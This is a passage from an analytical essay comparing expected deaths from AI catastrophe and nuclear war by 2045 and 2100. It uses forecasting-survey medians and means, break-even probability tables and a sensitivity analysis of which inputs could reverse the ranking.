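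The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives a partial update using the same 10% threshold. Assuming rapid AI progress, its median forecasts to 2100 are 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. That leaves roughly 5% for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else combined, so on these figures AI is probably at least twice as likely as nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed only about 30% of the total risk to AI. Nuclear war could then be the larger danger, depending on how much of the other 70% it accounts for.

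Forecasters may be bad at estimating probabilities this small. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, but no one had tested them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, despite rewards for good arguments.

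### Break-even probabilities to 2045

The 2024 nuclear survey has a larger and newer sample for the nuclear estimate. The table combines the survey's medians for 2045, 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, with three possible average death tolls, and gives the break-even probability for AI in each case. The last column is based on the assumption that an AI catastrophe kills half of humanity on average.

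| Chance of nuclear catastrophe | Average nuclear toll | Expected deaths | Break-even if AI kills everyone | Break-even if AI kills half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 million | 5 million | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 1 billion | 50 million | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 5 billion | 250 million | 3% | 6% |
| 1% | 100 million | 1 million | 0.012% | 0.024% |
| 1% | 1 billion | 10 million | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 5 billion | 50 million | 0.6% | 1.2% |

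For example, a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion people gives 50 million expected deaths, which is 0.6% of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Anyone who accepts those two nuclear estimates and thinks AI has more than a 0.6% chance of killing everyone by 2045 should expect more deaths from AI than from nuclear war.

The rows with a toll of 5 billion are upper bounds, because reaching that toll would require nearly every war above the survey's threshold of 10 million deaths to be a full exchange followed by the worst famine in the published models. Williams and colleagues did not ask separately about larger wars, though they expected rare and very deadly ones to account for much of the value of preventing nuclear war.

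The average death toll depends on how often a qualifying war becomes a full exchange. If a quarter of these wars killed 5 billion people and the rest killed 100 million, the average would be about 1.3 billion. If only one in twenty of them killed 5 billion, it would be about 350 million.

The tournament gives a rough check on this. Its nuclear experts gave a 3.4% chance by 2050 of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 0.12% a year. That is half the yearly rate that the 2024 experts gave for wars that kill 10 million. So perhaps half of the wars covered by the 2024 experts' 5% would kill at least 820 million people, which puts the average death toll above 400 million. If the larger half killed 30% of humanity on average and the rest killed 100 million people each, the average would again be about 1.3 billion. The comparison doesn't work for the superforecasters, as an earlier section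 noted, but it supports 1 billion as a reasonable middle value for someone who uses the experts' 5%.

The toll of 100 million suits someone who doubts that a large amount of soot would reach the stratosphere. Most deaths would then come from the explosions, which kill 360 million people in the largest war in the famine studies. With a toll of 100 million, an AI extinction risk of only 0.06% gives as many expected deaths as the experts' 5% nuclear risk.

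### If AI leaves survivors

The last column assumes that an AI takeover would kill half of humanity, which doubles every break-even probability. That share is Greenblatt's guess in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. John Clark Levin disagrees about the pattern of deaths. He thinks people would fight back, and that the result would be either relatively few deaths or extinction. His average for a takeover is about 89% of humanity killed, which would raise the middle row's break-even from 0.6% to only about 0.7%.

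Greenblatt doubts that it matters much for most people's decisions whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people on average. Whether it matters for this ranking depends on how likely a takeover is. At a 10% chance of takeover, AI's expected deaths are about 205 million if 25% are killed and 740 million if 90% are, both above the middle row's 50 million for nuclear war. At a 1% chance, they are about 20 million and 74 million, so which danger ranks first depends on the share killed.

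If the AI total also included disasters short of a takeover, a lower chance of takeover would be enough to match the nuclear total. For example, a 1% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity (both numbers are invented) would add 8 million expected deaths. To match the middle row's 50 million expected nuclear deaths, the chance of a takeover that killed half of humanity would then need to be 1%, down from 1.2%.

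### Why medians understate expected deaths

The 5% and the 1% are medians, which don't depend on how high the highest answers are. Suppose five forecasters give a nuclear catastrophe chances of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 7.3%. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the overall chance of the catastrophe is the mean. With an average toll of 1 billion, the mean gives 73 million expected deaths and the median gives 10 million. If the last forecaster had said 60%, the median would still be 1%, but the expected deaths calculated from the mean would rise to 133 million.

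Real forecasts of these risks are lopsided in the same way. The spread of the 2024 experts' answers implies a mean of roughly 9% or higher, against a median of 5%. The superforecasters' quartiles and standard deviation imply a mean of at least about 1.7%, against a median of 1%. Assuming a nuclear catastrophe would kill 1 billion people, using the means instead of the medians raises the expected toll from 50 million to at least about 90 million on the experts' figures, and from 10 million to at least about 17 million on the superforecasters'.

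The AI figures rise too, so the effect on the ranking isn't obvious. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) compared medians and means for the yearly risk of extinction up to 2100, pooling forecasts from superforecasters and experts.

| Yearly extinction risk | Median | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% | 9 |
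| Nuclear weapons | 0.00128% | 0.0208% | 16 |

The median forecast is ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, and the mean is about six times as high. Grilo excluded forecasts of exactly zero (seven for AI and ten for nuclear weapons), but including them would lower the means by less than 7%.

The means depend heavily on the highest answers. The highest nuclear answer was 0.885% a year, equivalent to a 50% chance that nuclear weapons wipe out humanity by 2100, and it accounts for more than a quarter of the nuclear mean. The highest AI answer, equivalent to about 92% by 2100, accounts for about a sixth of the AI mean. Someone who finds a 50% chance of nuclear extinction absurd can reasonably give that forecaster less weight than the others, which lowers the nuclear mean considerably.

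For surveys that include outcomes short of extinction, the correction from median to mean can instead raise the AI estimate more than the nuclear one. The mean among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was more than three times the median, while the mean among nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 was perhaps twice the median. The comparison has to use the same statistic for both dangers, because using a mean for one and a median for the other could by itself produce a severalfold difference.

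### Which inputs can reverse the ranking

For the most extreme AI estimates, the choice of row in the break-even table doesn't change which risk has the higher expected death toll. Grilo's 0.004% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 means about 330,000 expected deaths, fewer than the smallest nuclear total in the table. Christiano's 10% chance of takeover in the next year means 410 million if half of humanity dies, more than the largest nuclear total. At a 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe, the average war would have to kill everyone alive to match that figure, so no new finding about soot or crops could make the nuclear toll higher.

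Most of the other forecasts fall between these extremes, where several inputs can determine which death toll is larger. One example compares the middle row's 50 million expected deaths from nuclear war with a 2% chance by 2045 of an AI catastrophe that kills half of humanity, which gives 82 million expected deaths. The 2% is near the bottom of the rough range implied by the 2026 panel's forecasts to 2050. The table shows how far each input would have to change, with the others fixed, for the two tolls to be equal.

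| Input | Test case | Value at which the tolls are equal | Values discussed in earlier sections or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 2% | 1.2% | 0.004% to well over 10% |
| Share of humanity killed by it | 50% | 30% | 10% to 100% |
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe | 5% | 8.2% | 1% to 10% |
| Average deaths in it | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 100 million to 5 billion |

Changes to any of the four inputs can reverse the ranking. The chance of an AI catastrophe has by far the widest range, followed by the nuclear toll, which varies fiftyfold. The chance of nuclear catastrophe would have to exceed 8.2% to reverse the ranking. It does if we use the experts' mean, or double their median to allow for events since 2024. The share of people killed by AI matters less than its range suggests, because most estimates for an AI takeover lie between half and nearly everyone, and AI's expected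 toll is higher throughout that range.

The cut-off date is a fifth such input. If the yearly risk of nuclear war stays constant, extending the count from 2045 to 2100 would raise the expected toll of nuclear war among people alive today from 50 million to about 135 million. That would be higher than AI's toll if the danger from AI had passed by 2045. But the tournament's AI experts expected more than half of the AI risk before 2100 to come after 2050, and in that case a later cut-off would raise both tolls.

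Other corrections are too small to change which toll is larger in the test case. About 15% of people alive today will have died of other causes by 2045, which lowers both tolls somewhat. Attributing a tenth of the nuclear toll to AI, because AI might start some of those wars, would move 5 million deaths from the nuclear toll to the AI toll. This could matter only if the totals were already close.

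Taking the nuclear and AI estimates from different groups can reverse which risk looks deadlier, and the reversal reflects no one's actual views. If catastrophes that leave survivors kill 30% of people on average, the forecasts of the tournament's nuclear experts imply 91 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2050, and those of its superforecasters imply 20 million from AI. Nuclear weapons then look more than four times as deadly as AI. Pairing the superforecasters' nuclear figure of 46 million with the AI experts' AI figure of 186 million makes AI look about four times as deadly as nuclear weapons.
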